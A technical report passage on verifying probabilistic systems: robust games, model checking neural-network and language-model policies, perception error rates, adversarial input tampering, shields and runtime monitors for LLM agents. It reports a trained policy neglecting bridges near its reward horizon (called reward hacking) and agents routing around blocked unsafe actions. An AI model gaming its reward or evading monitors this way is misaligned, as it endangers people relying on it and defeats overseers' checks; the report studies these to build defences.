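The algorithm therefore tests each candidate. For each player, it fixes the other player's strategy and computes the most the player could gain by deviating, under the probabilities that favour the deviation most. Computing this gain is an ordinary interval MDP problem. The algorithm discards the candidate if either player could gain more than ε, and stops if no candidates remain.

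#### Benchmarks

He and Parker added these methods to PRISM-games and compared the running times with those for games with exact probabilities. They took existing models and turned every probability other than 0 and 1 into a range, usually of ±0.01. These are some of their results on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Game | Type of query | States | Exact probabilities | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
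| two robots on a 12 × 12 grid | enemies | 20,450 | 16 s | 32 s |
| user-centric network | enemies | 104,897 | 3,526 s | 3,729 s |
| ALOHA | enemies | 2,237,981 | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |
| two robots on a 12 × 12 grid | equilibrium | 20,450 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s |
| medium access protocol | equilibrium | 33,886 | 1,148 s | 6,109 s |
| ALOHA with a deadline | equilibrium | 413,035 | 4.0 s | 3,306 s |

For games between enemies, using ranges at most doubled the running time in the comparisons that He and Parker highlight. The largest ALOHA model ran faster with ranges because value iteration needed fewer updates. Computing equilibria could take several hundred times as long with ranges as without them, and the largest model that finished within two hours had about 400,000 states.

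The number of actions affects solving time more than the number of states. With exact probabilities, computing the equilibrium took four seconds for ALOHA and 19 minutes for the medium access protocol, although the ALOHA model has twelve times as many states. In most ALOHA states each player has only one action, while in the medium access protocol the two sides have about two and four actions on average.

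Replacing exact probabilities with small ranges can noticeably change the answers. In a game between a radio user and a jammer, the user's best guaranteed probability of getting through in at least half of 12 time slots fell from 0.77 to 0.71. For queries that minimise an expected time or cost, the reported values are also lower with ranges. For example, one robot's expected time to its goal fell from 13.15 to 12.84. If nature were working against the robot, ranges that include the original probabilities could only raise this time, so nature seems to have been on the robot's side in these queries. An engineer should not use such values as worst-case guarantees.

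In one benchmark, each of two robots tries to minimise its own expected time to its goal, and the program found no robust equilibrium. The engineer could collect more data to narrow the ranges, accept a larger ε, or give up on cooperation and compute what each robot can guarantee by itself. The last option works because a game with ranges always has a value when the players are enemies.

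## Checking policies and perception built from neural networks

In the report so far, a model checker has computed each strategy itself, as a table of states and actions. Many autonomous systems instead act on the output of a neural network. Machine-learning researchers call such a strategy a policy and usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network's weights over many simulated runs to earn more reward. A high average reward doesn't show how often the system will crash, and nobody can work that out by reading hundreds of thousands of weights.

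Neural networks also handle perception by turning a camera image into a statement, such as "the east gate is blocked", that an ordinary controller acts on. Checking these networks requires different methods from checking policies, because a model checker can compute a policy's input from a state of the model but has no camera images to give a perception network.

### One action per state

A policy picks one action in each state, so it turns an MDP into an induced Markov chain. A program can build this chain without looking inside the network:

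1. Start in the initial state.
2. Convert the state into the numbers that the network takes as input, run the network, and read off its action.
3. Add every state to which this action can lead, with the probabilities from the MDP.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new ones appear.

Suppose a trained network selects the short route from the depot in the original drone example. The program adds the goal and the crash state to the chain and then stops. It doesn't run the network for the midpoint, because the drone never gets there, so the chain has three states instead of the MDP's four.

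COOL-MC, a research tool first published in 2022, builds chains in this way and passes them to Storm. It runs the network once per reachable state, so a bigger network only makes each run slower. Methods that analyse the weights directly depend much more on the network's size and design. However, COOL-MC needs a model with finitely many states and actions, and a policy without memory. If the network picks an action that isn't available, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. The result then applies to the network together with this rule, so the real controller needs the same rule.

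### A policy for maintaining bridges

Gross (2026) applied the tool *COOL-MC* to a policy that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), which drops by at most one level a year without maintenance. Every year the policy chooses for each bridge between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. It has 10 units to spend in each four-year period. The reward for a year without a failure is 1 minus a penalty for money spent. Gross trained the policy, a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, on 10,000 simulated runs.

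The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. To find the probability of a failure, COOL-MC built a chain of 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole computation took 51 seconds. The chain's size varies with the query because COOL-MC stops exploring wherever the answer is already determined.

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain |
|---|---|---|
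| a bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 |
| a bridge falls to critical condition | 0.119 | 13,766 |
| a bridge falls to poor condition | 0.362 | 5,174 |
| the budget runs out | 0.000001 | 27,033 |

Gross also solved the full MDP and found that the minimum probability of each event is zero. For this model, an engineer would therefore do better to use the model checker's strategy than the trained network. Checking a trained policy is more useful when the full MDP is too large to solve but the part that the policy reaches is not.

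COOL-MC can also change the network's input without changing the bridges themselves, then rebuild the chain. When Gross replaced the exact condition of bridge 1 with one of three coarse grades, the failure probability stayed at 3.5 per cent. Fixing the time input to the last four years raised the probability to 7.5 per cent, while fixing it to any other four-year period had no such effect. Gross concludes that the policy has learned to neglect the bridges towards the end, because a failure after year 20 does not reduce its reward, and calls this a form of reward hacking. The neglect would be hard to detect from the average reward, because it saves money and loses little reward.

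Gross took some of the deterioration rates from an earlier study and made up the rest, so the figure of 3.55 per cent is not evidence about real bridges. But the neglect is a property of the network and could also appear in a more realistic model.

### Language models as policies

A language model can also serve as a policy. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, add an encoder that writes the current state and the rules of the task into a prompt, and a parser that extracts an action from the reply. If the parser finds no valid action, it can use a default action. COOL-MC then builds the chain as usual, with one prompt per reachable state. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

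One of their tasks was Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one without falling into any of four holes. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The other tasks were to keep a taxi from running out of fuel and to trade shares without going bankrupt. The researchers compared five small open models with networks trained by reinforcement learning:

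| Policy | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| trained network | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral never reaches the goal, because its chain has only four states and any path from the start to the goal crosses at least seven squares. The chain's ten transitions match a policy that always tries to move up, which leaves the agent sliding along the top edge, where there are no holes. Mistral appears successful because the query covered only falling in. The query P=? [¬water U goal] would have returned 0 for Mistral and revealed the problem.

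DeepSeek's result of zero for the taxi also needs careful interpretation. Its chain has six states, and the parser found no valid action in two of the replies, so the result depends on both the language model and the fallback.

Running the language models took most of the time. DeepSeek needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while Llama needed 13 seconds, probably because DeepSeek writes out long reasoning before each answer. All five models were small even by the standards of October 2025, so their poor scores are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

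### Networks written by language models

A language model can instead write the policy once and not be used again. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the code of an MDP, a required property and the shape of an empty network. Each model had to write every weight as a number, without training the network.

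This is possible because small networks can express exact rules. Many networks are built from the function relu(z) = max(0, z). For a whole number f, such as the fuel level, the expression

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

equals 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. With c = 4, a fuel level of 6 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a level of 3 gives 0 − 0 = 0. Two neurons can therefore test whether there are at least four units of fuel, and a neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests into a rule.

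The language model also lists the actions its network should pick in some states, and a program checks that the network picks them. In an optional second step, the language model receives the states where its network picks a suboptimal action and can edit the weights. Finally, Storm checks the induced chain. If the property fails, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and it edits the weights again.

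Gross ran each language model three times on Frozen Lake, a taxi task, and a stock market task. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the best possible probability before any repair. On Frozen Lake, this is a 0.822 probability of reaching the goal. The remaining risk of 0.178 is about the same as for the trained network in the earlier study.

The six taxi networks were written to complete two jobs. Gross checked them, unchanged, in a model with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. Those two act wrongly only after the second job, so the two-job check could not have found the fault.

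A further experiment added a safety requirement. The taxi had to complete both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel:

P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2].

All six runs ended with a network that met the requirement. In one of them, the first network met it although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. The second step raised this share to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored it to 1. The share of states with an optimal action is a poor guide to whether a network meets the requirement, because it counts states that the taxi never visits, and a single wrong action on the taxi's path can break the requirement.

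The largest of these models has 16,496 states, and the networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Storm can solve such models directly. Even at this size, 40 of the 95 replies contained a network of the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. Gross also can't rule out that Frozen Lake or the other tasks were in the language models' training data.

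### What "verified" covers

Anyone can repeat the check on a network with fixed weights and get the same answer. When the policy is a language model, "verified" is a narrower claim that covers only the modelled environment, one seed, and the exact prompt, parser and version of the language model.

The seed matters because language models normally draw their replies at random. Suppose a model sends the drone by the long route 70 per cent of the time and by the short route otherwise. The drone's true probability of success is then about 0.932. With a fixed seed, the model gives the same reply on every visit to the depot, so the check returns either 0.95 or 0.889.

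Rare replies are a bigger worry because the check can miss them. Suppose each reply has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being disastrous. A chain with 20 states will contain no disastrous reply with probability 0.82, and the check will then report no risk. But an agent that makes 100 decisions without a fixed seed will draw at least one disastrous reply with probability 0.63.

Checking the random policy itself requires the probability of each action, which the software Gross and colleagues used to run their language models did not provide. An engineer could repeat each prompt many times and compute a range for each action's probability, as for any other unknown transition. Choosing the most likely word at every step would remove the randomness in principle, but Gross notes that cloud services don't guarantee identical replies even then.

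Most agents in use also keep their conversation history. Each reply then depends on everything said before, so every history needs its own state. The chain soon becomes too big to build for all but short tasks.

A policy that is optimal in the model can still have a weakness, such as relying heavily on one input. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to choose fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, using a model derived from the records of about 17,000 patients. Under the network's policy, patients in the model survive with probability 0.8751, the maximum possible in that model. Gross then shuffled the values of one input at a time to see which input most affected the network's decisions. In 93.4 per cent of states, the most influential input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours.

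The network may therefore have learned to continue whatever treatment the patient was already getting. This works in the model, where past doses correlate with the patient's condition, but it could fail in a hospital with different treatment habits. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and the benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide treatment.

### Replacing perception with error rates

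In an earlier version of the drone example, one of two gates was blocked, each with equal probability, and the drone had a sensor to detect which. Suppose the sensor is now a camera with a neural classifier. A model checker can't run the classifier, because the model's state records only which gate is blocked, and many images could match that state.

The usual solution is to replace the camera and the classifier with a confusion matrix. An engineer runs the classifier on test images whose correct answers are known, and records how often it gives each answer:

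| True state | Reports "east blocked" | Reports "west blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| east gate blocked | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| west gate blocked | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model uses these shares as transition probabilities. From each true state, it moves at random to one of the two reports, and the controller flies the drone through the gate reported open. If the east gate is blocked, the drone succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. If the west gate is blocked, it succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The average is 0.93, so the long route is more likely to succeed than the short one.

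The classifier is right 85 per cent of the time, but accuracy alone doesn't determine how safe the system is. Another classifier with the same accuracy but with the two error rates swapped would give the drone only 0.92, because it would more often send the drone into the blocked east gate, which is harder to squeeze through.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used confusion matrices to analyse an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways using a camera. They measured the matrices on a representative set of images and checked the whole loop of perception, control and movement. They also added a guard that monitors the network while the aircraft is moving.

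Calinescu and colleagues (2024) add checks on individual outputs, such as whether a small change to the image would change the classification, and use separate matrices for outputs that pass and outputs that fail. Suppose 75 per cent of the drone's images pass such a check, and the classifier is 95 per cent accurate on those and 55 per cent accurate on the rest. Overall accuracy is still 85 per cent. A drone that trusts every report succeeds with probability 0.925 if both gates have the same error rate. If it can instead hover until an image passes, and each new image has the same chance of passing, it succeeds with probability 0.975.

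#### When the substitution fails

The matrix may be estimated from too few images. With 100 test images for each gate, Hoeffding's inequality gives ranges of about ±0.15 at an overall error rate of 5 per cent. The drone's guaranteed probability of success on the long route is then only 0.856, so the robust choice is the short route. With 1,000 images for each gate, the guarantee rises to 0.907, and the long route is better again.

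The test images may also differ from the images the camera captures in use. If fog makes the classifier output "west blocked" every time, the drone always flies east and succeeds with probability 0.7, and testing on more sunny images would not reveal this.

Repeated images may share an error, as with sun glare in the earlier sensor example. A drone that takes three images and follows the majority succeeds with probability 0.971 if the errors are independent, but the probability stays at 0.93 if an error in one image always recurs in the other two. A model that draws a new random report at every step assumes independence, even if the engineer did not intend it.

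In a closed loop, the controller's actions also affect which images the network receives. An aircraft that drifts towards the edge of the taxiway gets views that are rare in the test set. If the network does worse on them, the aircraft may drift further. A single matrix misses this effect because it averages over all positions, but a separate matrix for each range of positions can capture it, given enough images from each range. Measured error rates are of very little use when an attacker picks the images, because the attacker can make errors as frequent as the network allows.

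### Games with a network inside

If the network's input is a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, the model can include the network itself. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) does this for two players who move at the same time. Each player has finitely many internal states and a network that sorts the current situation into one of finitely many classes, called percepts. The environment has a continuous state. In each round, both players choose actions, their internal states change at random, the environment's state changes by a fixed rule, and the networks compute new percepts.

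A continuous space has infinitely many states, but the network divides it into finitely many regions. Suppose the drone is up to 4 metres from a gate and flies 1 metre closer in each step, and its network reports "near" at any distance below 1.3 metres. Those distances form one region. From distances between 1.3 and 2.3 metres, the report changes to "near" after one step, from 2.3 to 3.3 after two, and from 3.3 to 4 after three. These four regions are enough to predict every report, so the model checker can treat each one as a single state.

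Yan and colleagues' value iteration works the same way. At each update, it splits the regions until all points in a region have the same percepts and rewards, and each joint action takes them all to the same regions. It then solves one matrix game per region. They proved that the values converge to the value of the game under assumptions that allow ReLU networks, whose regions have flat sides.

Their example is a game between two cars in a square car park with sides of length 4. A classifier assigns each car to one of 16 cells. The first car tries to park without a collision, and the second tries to collide with it and stop it parking. The rewards use the classifier's cells, so a crash counts only if the classifier puts both cars in the same cell. If it misplaces one, the computed strategy may not account for a real crash. The method also allows rewards that depend on the true positions,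 and these rewards are better suited to a safety analysis.

The objective is a discounted reward, not a probability of success. With the example's discount factor of 0.6, a crash ten steps away counts 0.6 per cent as much as an immediate one. Both players can also base their choices on details of the state that their networks do not output, so a real car may be unable to follow the resulting strategy.

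#### Two aircraft

*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studies players with separate goals and fixes the starting state and the number of steps, so only finitely many states can occur. A program can find these states by running the networks along every branch of play, much as COOL-MC does for a single policy. This works for any kind of network, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Without a limit on the number of steps, even some questions that involve no probabilities are undecidable for these games.

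The method was applied to two aircraft on a possible collision course. In each aircraft, a set of nine networks takes as input the difference in altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and recommends one of nine manoeuvres. The pilot then chooses an acceleration. The pilot's trust in the system has four levels and changes at random, with probabilities that depend on whether the pilot followed the last recommendation. In an equilibrium that maximises the difference in altitude, the aircraft reached a safe separation in fewer steps than when each treated the other as an adversary. The result holds for one starting position, and a different one needs a new computation.

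### Tampered observations

An attacker who can't move the drone may still be able to change what its network reads. Suppose the attacker can shift the input by at most ε, measured in some agreed way. In state s, with true input obs(s), the attacker can then bring about any action in the set

A_ε(s) = { π(o′) : ‖o′ − obs(s)‖ ≤ ε },

where π(o′) is the policy's action for input o′. If this set contains several actions, the attacker chooses between them. The model is no longer a Markov chain but an MDP in which the attacker makes all the choices, and its maximum failure probability is the worst that tampering can do. If the set contains a single action in every reachable state, tampering changes nothing.

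Suppose the drone's network reads 1 if the east gate is blocked and 0 if the west gate is, and flies west whenever the reading is above 0.5. With ε = 0.3 the attacker can't change the drone's choice, and the drone always succeeds. With ε = 0.6 the attacker can always send it to the blocked gate, and its probability of success is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the gate.

A budget can also limit how often the attacker tampers. Suppose the drone passes two pairs of gates, with the blocked gate redrawn for each pair, and the attacker can tamper only once. An attacker who always tampers at the first pair reduces the drone's probability of success to 0.5. The attacker does better by tampering at the first pair only if the east gate is blocked there, and otherwise waiting for the second, which reduces the probability to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. The model checker can find such a strategy only if the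 state includes the attacker's remaining budget.

In the sepsis study, Gross describes how COOL-MC can alter a policy's input and check the chain again. One fixed alteration gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. For the bridges, always reporting the last four years raised the failure probability to 7.5 per cent, but an attacker who could report any year at any time might raise it further.

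Finding every action in A_ε(s) is the hard part. If the inputs are a few whole numbers, a program can try every combination. The sepsis policy has 47 inputs, and letting each one stay the same or move one step up or down would give more than 10²² combinations for every state. A search for damaging inputs will find some of the actions, but if it misses any, the computed failure probability may be too low. Tools that analyse the network's weights can instead compute a set that certainly contains every possible action, and perhaps a few impossible ones. The resulting failure probability is an upper bound, though it may be far too high.

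## Planning, shielding and monitoring while a system runs

An engineer who has checked the drone's model before take-off can keep using it during the flight. A planner solves the model again as new data arrives and follows the new strategy. A shield lets another program, such as a neural network, make the decisions but blocks the dangerous ones. A monitor tracks the probability of staying safe and raises an alarm when it gets too low, but doesn't change what the drone does.

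| Use | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| planning | updated model, current state, goal | best strategy | next action |
| shielding | current state, proposed action | lowest achievable risk after that action | allow or block |
| monitoring | current state | probability of staying safe | alarm or no alarm |

### Planning with an updated model

Suppose the drone's flight log shows a crash probability of 0.05 on the last leg of the long route in the morning, but 0.15 in the afternoon. The long route then succeeds with probability 0.95 in the morning and 0.85 in the afternoon. If the short route still succeeds with probability 8/9, the drone should switch to it at midday. A planner that solves the model with the current figures will make this switch without a hand-written rule.

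Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, describe wheeled robots that planned their routes like this. In an office, the robots checked fire doors and looked for unusual activity. In a care home, they guided visitors and accompanied residents on walks. Each robot had a map of important places and the connections between them, and it repeated four steps:

1. Log the outcome and duration of every trip between neighbouring places.
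2. Fit recurring patterns to the log, and use them to predict how likely each connection is to be passable at a given time and how long it will take.
3. Put these predictions into an MDP built from the map, and solve it for the current destination.
4. Follow the resulting strategy, which favours quick and reliable connections.

The robots completed two deployments in each setting, working for 104 days in total and travelling 116 km. The longest run without expert help was 7 days in 2014 and 28 days in 2015. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

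It's hard to tell how much of this success came from the MDP. Hawes and colleagues attribute the short runs of 2014 mostly to fragile software, which they had fixed by 2015. The robots also had ways to recover when they could not find a path, such as retrying, reversing the way they had come or asking someone for help. These worked in 707 of 1,700 attempts in 2015. The deployments show that a robot can keep updating and solving an MDP for weeks in a working building, but they don't show how much this helps, because the researchers did not compare the computed routes with hand-designed ones.

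A survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues mentions a real-world trial in which autonomous underwater vehicles had to retrieve data from a network of sensors. The vehicles' planning system used probabilistic model checking, and the strategies it computed outperformed the existing hand-designed ones. The survey doesn't give the length of the trial or the size of the improvement.

Like the drone that stopped testing its long route, a robot that avoids a corridor collects no more data about it. The care-home robot faced a similar problem when choosing where and when to offer information on its touch screen, so it made some visits at places and times where use of the screen was uncertain. Successful interactions per day rose over the deployment, though there was no control group.

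### Shielding

A reinforcement learning program learns partly by trying random actions, some of which may be disastrous. A shield restricts its choices during and after training.

Let r(s) be the lowest probability, over all strategies, of reaching an unsafe state from s. The lowest achievable risk of action a in state s is

```
risk(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · r(s′)
```

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the probability of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The simplest shield allows the action if risk(s, a) is at most some limit θ. A model checker can compute all the risks in advance, so at run time the shield only has to look them up.

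In the original drone model, the lowest crash probability from the depot is 0.05. The long route has this risk, and the short route has risk 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.105. Now suppose that on windy days the crash probabilities rise to 0.3 on the short route and 0.2 on the last leg of the long one. The table compares a fixed limit of 0.1 with a rule that allows up to twice the lowest risk available:

| Weather | Route | Lowest achievable risk | Fixed limit of 0.1 | Twice the lowest risk |
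|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | short | 0.105 | block | block |
| calm | long | 0.05 | allow | allow |
| windy | short | 0.32 | block | allow |
| windy | long | 0.2 | block | allow |

#### When every action is risky

With the fixed limit, the drone has no permitted action on a windy day. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a if

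```
c · risk(s, a) ≤ min over b of risk(s, b)
```

for some c between 0 and 1. Setting c to 0.5 gives the rule in the last column. The safest action always passes, but on a windy day so does the short route, with its 32 per cent risk of a crash. The rule has the opposite problem if the drone can wait at the depot forever. Waiting has no risk, so for any c above zero the shield blocks every other action and the drone never takes off.

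Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the fixed limit but add a fallback. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows any action whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest. With their margin of 0.01, the shield makes the drone take the long route on a windy day, and the drone still crashes with probability 0.2. A shield can't make the drone safer than the best strategy in the model, so an engineer who wants the drone to stay on the ground in high wind has to include waiting as an action.

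#### How far ahead to look

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, because it records which dots are left. The dots don't affect the player's safety, and leaving them out reduces the model to about 10¹² states. This was still too many, so they computed the risks over only the next ten steps, in many separate models of about a million states each. The computation for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

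These are the shares of games won during 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340. In a warehouse with several forklift trucks, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit increased the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent.

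A test by Brorholt and colleagues shows more directly what a short lookahead can miss. An agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, while the other offers a higher reward but carries a risk at every step. When the shield checked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its runs ended unsafely. When the shield checked 100 steps ahead, no runs ended unsafely.

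#### Small risks that add up

Even a shield with unlimited lookahead may not keep the total risk below its limit. Suppose the drone makes five trips a day, and on each trip it can take either a shortcut with a 4 per cent risk of a crash or a safe route with no risk. With a limit of 5 per cent, the shield allows the shortcut every time, because it calculates the risk of each shortcut as if the drone will take the safe route on all later trips. A drone that always takes the shortcut crashes during the day with probability 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent.

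The shield could record the risk already taken, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the drone is sent to site A or site B with equal probability, and each site has a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk of a crash. A strategy that takes the shortcut at only one site has a total risk of 5 per cent, while one that takes it at both has a risk of 10 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent and the drone is at A, the shield can't determine what the drone would have done at B. To guarantee the limit, it has to block at least one of the shortcuts, which also blocks the safe strategy of taking only that shortcut. No shield can therefore both guarantee the limit and allow every safe strategy.

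Heck and colleagues instead build a shield that guarantees the limit and allows as much as it can. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. A program then checks recorded choices one at a time and permits each one if the worst strategy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the example, the program permits whichever shortcut it checks first and keeps the other blocked.

The shield can keep growing while the drone is in service, but it must change only between missions. If it changed during a mission, it could permit the shortcut at A whenever the drone was at A, and the one at B whenever the drone was at B. The drone would then always take a shortcut, and its total risk would be 10 per cent.

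The researchers tested their shields on simulated delivery drones whose controllers ignored safety. With a limit of 0.2, the crash probabilities were as follows, with the share of the controller's choices that each shield allowed in brackets:

| Map | No shield | Safest actions only | Limit on each choice | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
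| larger | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

On the smaller map, the shield that judged each choice separately never intervened, and the drone exceeded the limit. On the larger map, the same shield kept the drone within the limit and allowed more choices than the shield built from records, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

#### Learning the probabilities at the same time

These shields need a model with known probabilities, which a learning agent often lacks. Brorholt and colleagues assume only that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. After every 1,000 training runs, a program uses the data the agent has collected to estimate a new interval MDP and computes a new shield from it. If the limit on risk is 20 per cent and an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

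A cautious shield can stop the agent from collecting the data that would show a blocked action to be safe, so the researchers let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5 per cent of steps. This makes training less safe, but without it the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

In a test where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, 99.2 per cent of runs ended unsafely without a shield. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4 per cent, but the average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield given the exact probabilities was about as safe, with an average reward of 19.9. Slightly less than half of the lost reward was therefore due to enforcing safety, and the rest to not having the exact probabilities.

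The adaptive shield did worse in a test with two aircraft on crossing paths. With the final strategy, 8.3 per cent of runs were unsafe, above the 5 per cent limit. The shield mostly had to use its fallback, and it kept the aircraft on the first route it had explored because the ranges for other routes were still wide.

### Monitoring

A shield needs a list of the agent's possible actions, which is hard to write for a language-model agent that can issue almost any command. A monitor needs only a Markov chain of how the agent usually behaves. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn such a chain from recorded runs. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in five steps:

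1. **Choose the predicates.** A predicate is a statement that is either true or false at any moment. Here there are three: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state, and the engineer marks the unsafe ones.
2. **Count transitions.** A program translates the recorded runs into these states and counts the moves between them. For example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off.
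3. **Smooth the counts.** The program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the engineer considers possible, including those that never occurred. If n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of moves from s and k(s) is the number of possible next states, the estimated probability is (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s)).
4. **Solve the chain.** PRISM evaluates the PCTL query P=? [G ¬unsafe], which gives the probability of staying safe from each state.
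5. **Watch and intervene.** While the robot works, the monitor translates its situation into a state and looks up the probability. If this is below a threshold, it stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. The warning contains the safety rule, the current state and the predicted danger, and the language model decides what to do next.

Smoothing matters because the records may contain no accidents at all. Suppose the drone completed all 30 of its recorded deliveries but left its flight corridor 8 times along the way, returning safely each time. From the corridor it can either deliver the parcel or leave, and from outside it can either return or crash. After smoothing, the probability of leaving the corridor is 9/40 and the probability of crashing once outside is 1/10. If x and y are the probabilities of staying safe from inside and outside, then

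x = 31/40 + (9/40) · y and y = (9/10) · x,

so x is about 0.97 and y about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the drone leaves the corridor. Without smoothing, both probabilities would be 1 and it would never raise one. The entire estimated risk comes from the added counts, so it reflects the size of the data set more than any evidence about crashes.

A run also needs an end, such as a completed delivery. Without one, the probability of staying safe would be zero, as with the endless patrol, and the engineer would have to ask about a limited number of steps instead.

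#### Warnings on the road

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The rules to monitor were traffic laws, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, and a ban on collisions. For laws with a deadline, they added a countdown to the state. They learned a chain from 30 recorded runs for each of seven scenarios and measured how long before a violation the alarm came:

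| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median | Longest warning | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also produced a false alarm on every safe run, so it does not show predictive ability. The result at a threshold of 0.3 is more useful, although the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios, too late for most interventions.

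#### Stopping or warning a household agent

The second test used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a household robot in a simulator. Wang and colleagues again learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
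| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the original task completion. Stopping it at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but kept less than a fifth of the original task completion. Warning at a threshold of 0.9 was better on both measures than stopping at 0.5, so stopping makes sense mainly where an accident is far worse than an unfinished task.

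Solving the chain took about 430 milliseconds per decision, but because the chain doesn't change, the program can solve it in advance. Looking up the answer then added less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

These figures may not carry over to other agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, but the agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. A chain learned from unmonitored runs can't predict these routes, because it describes how the agent behaves when nobody intervenes.

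#### Is a memoryless model good enough?

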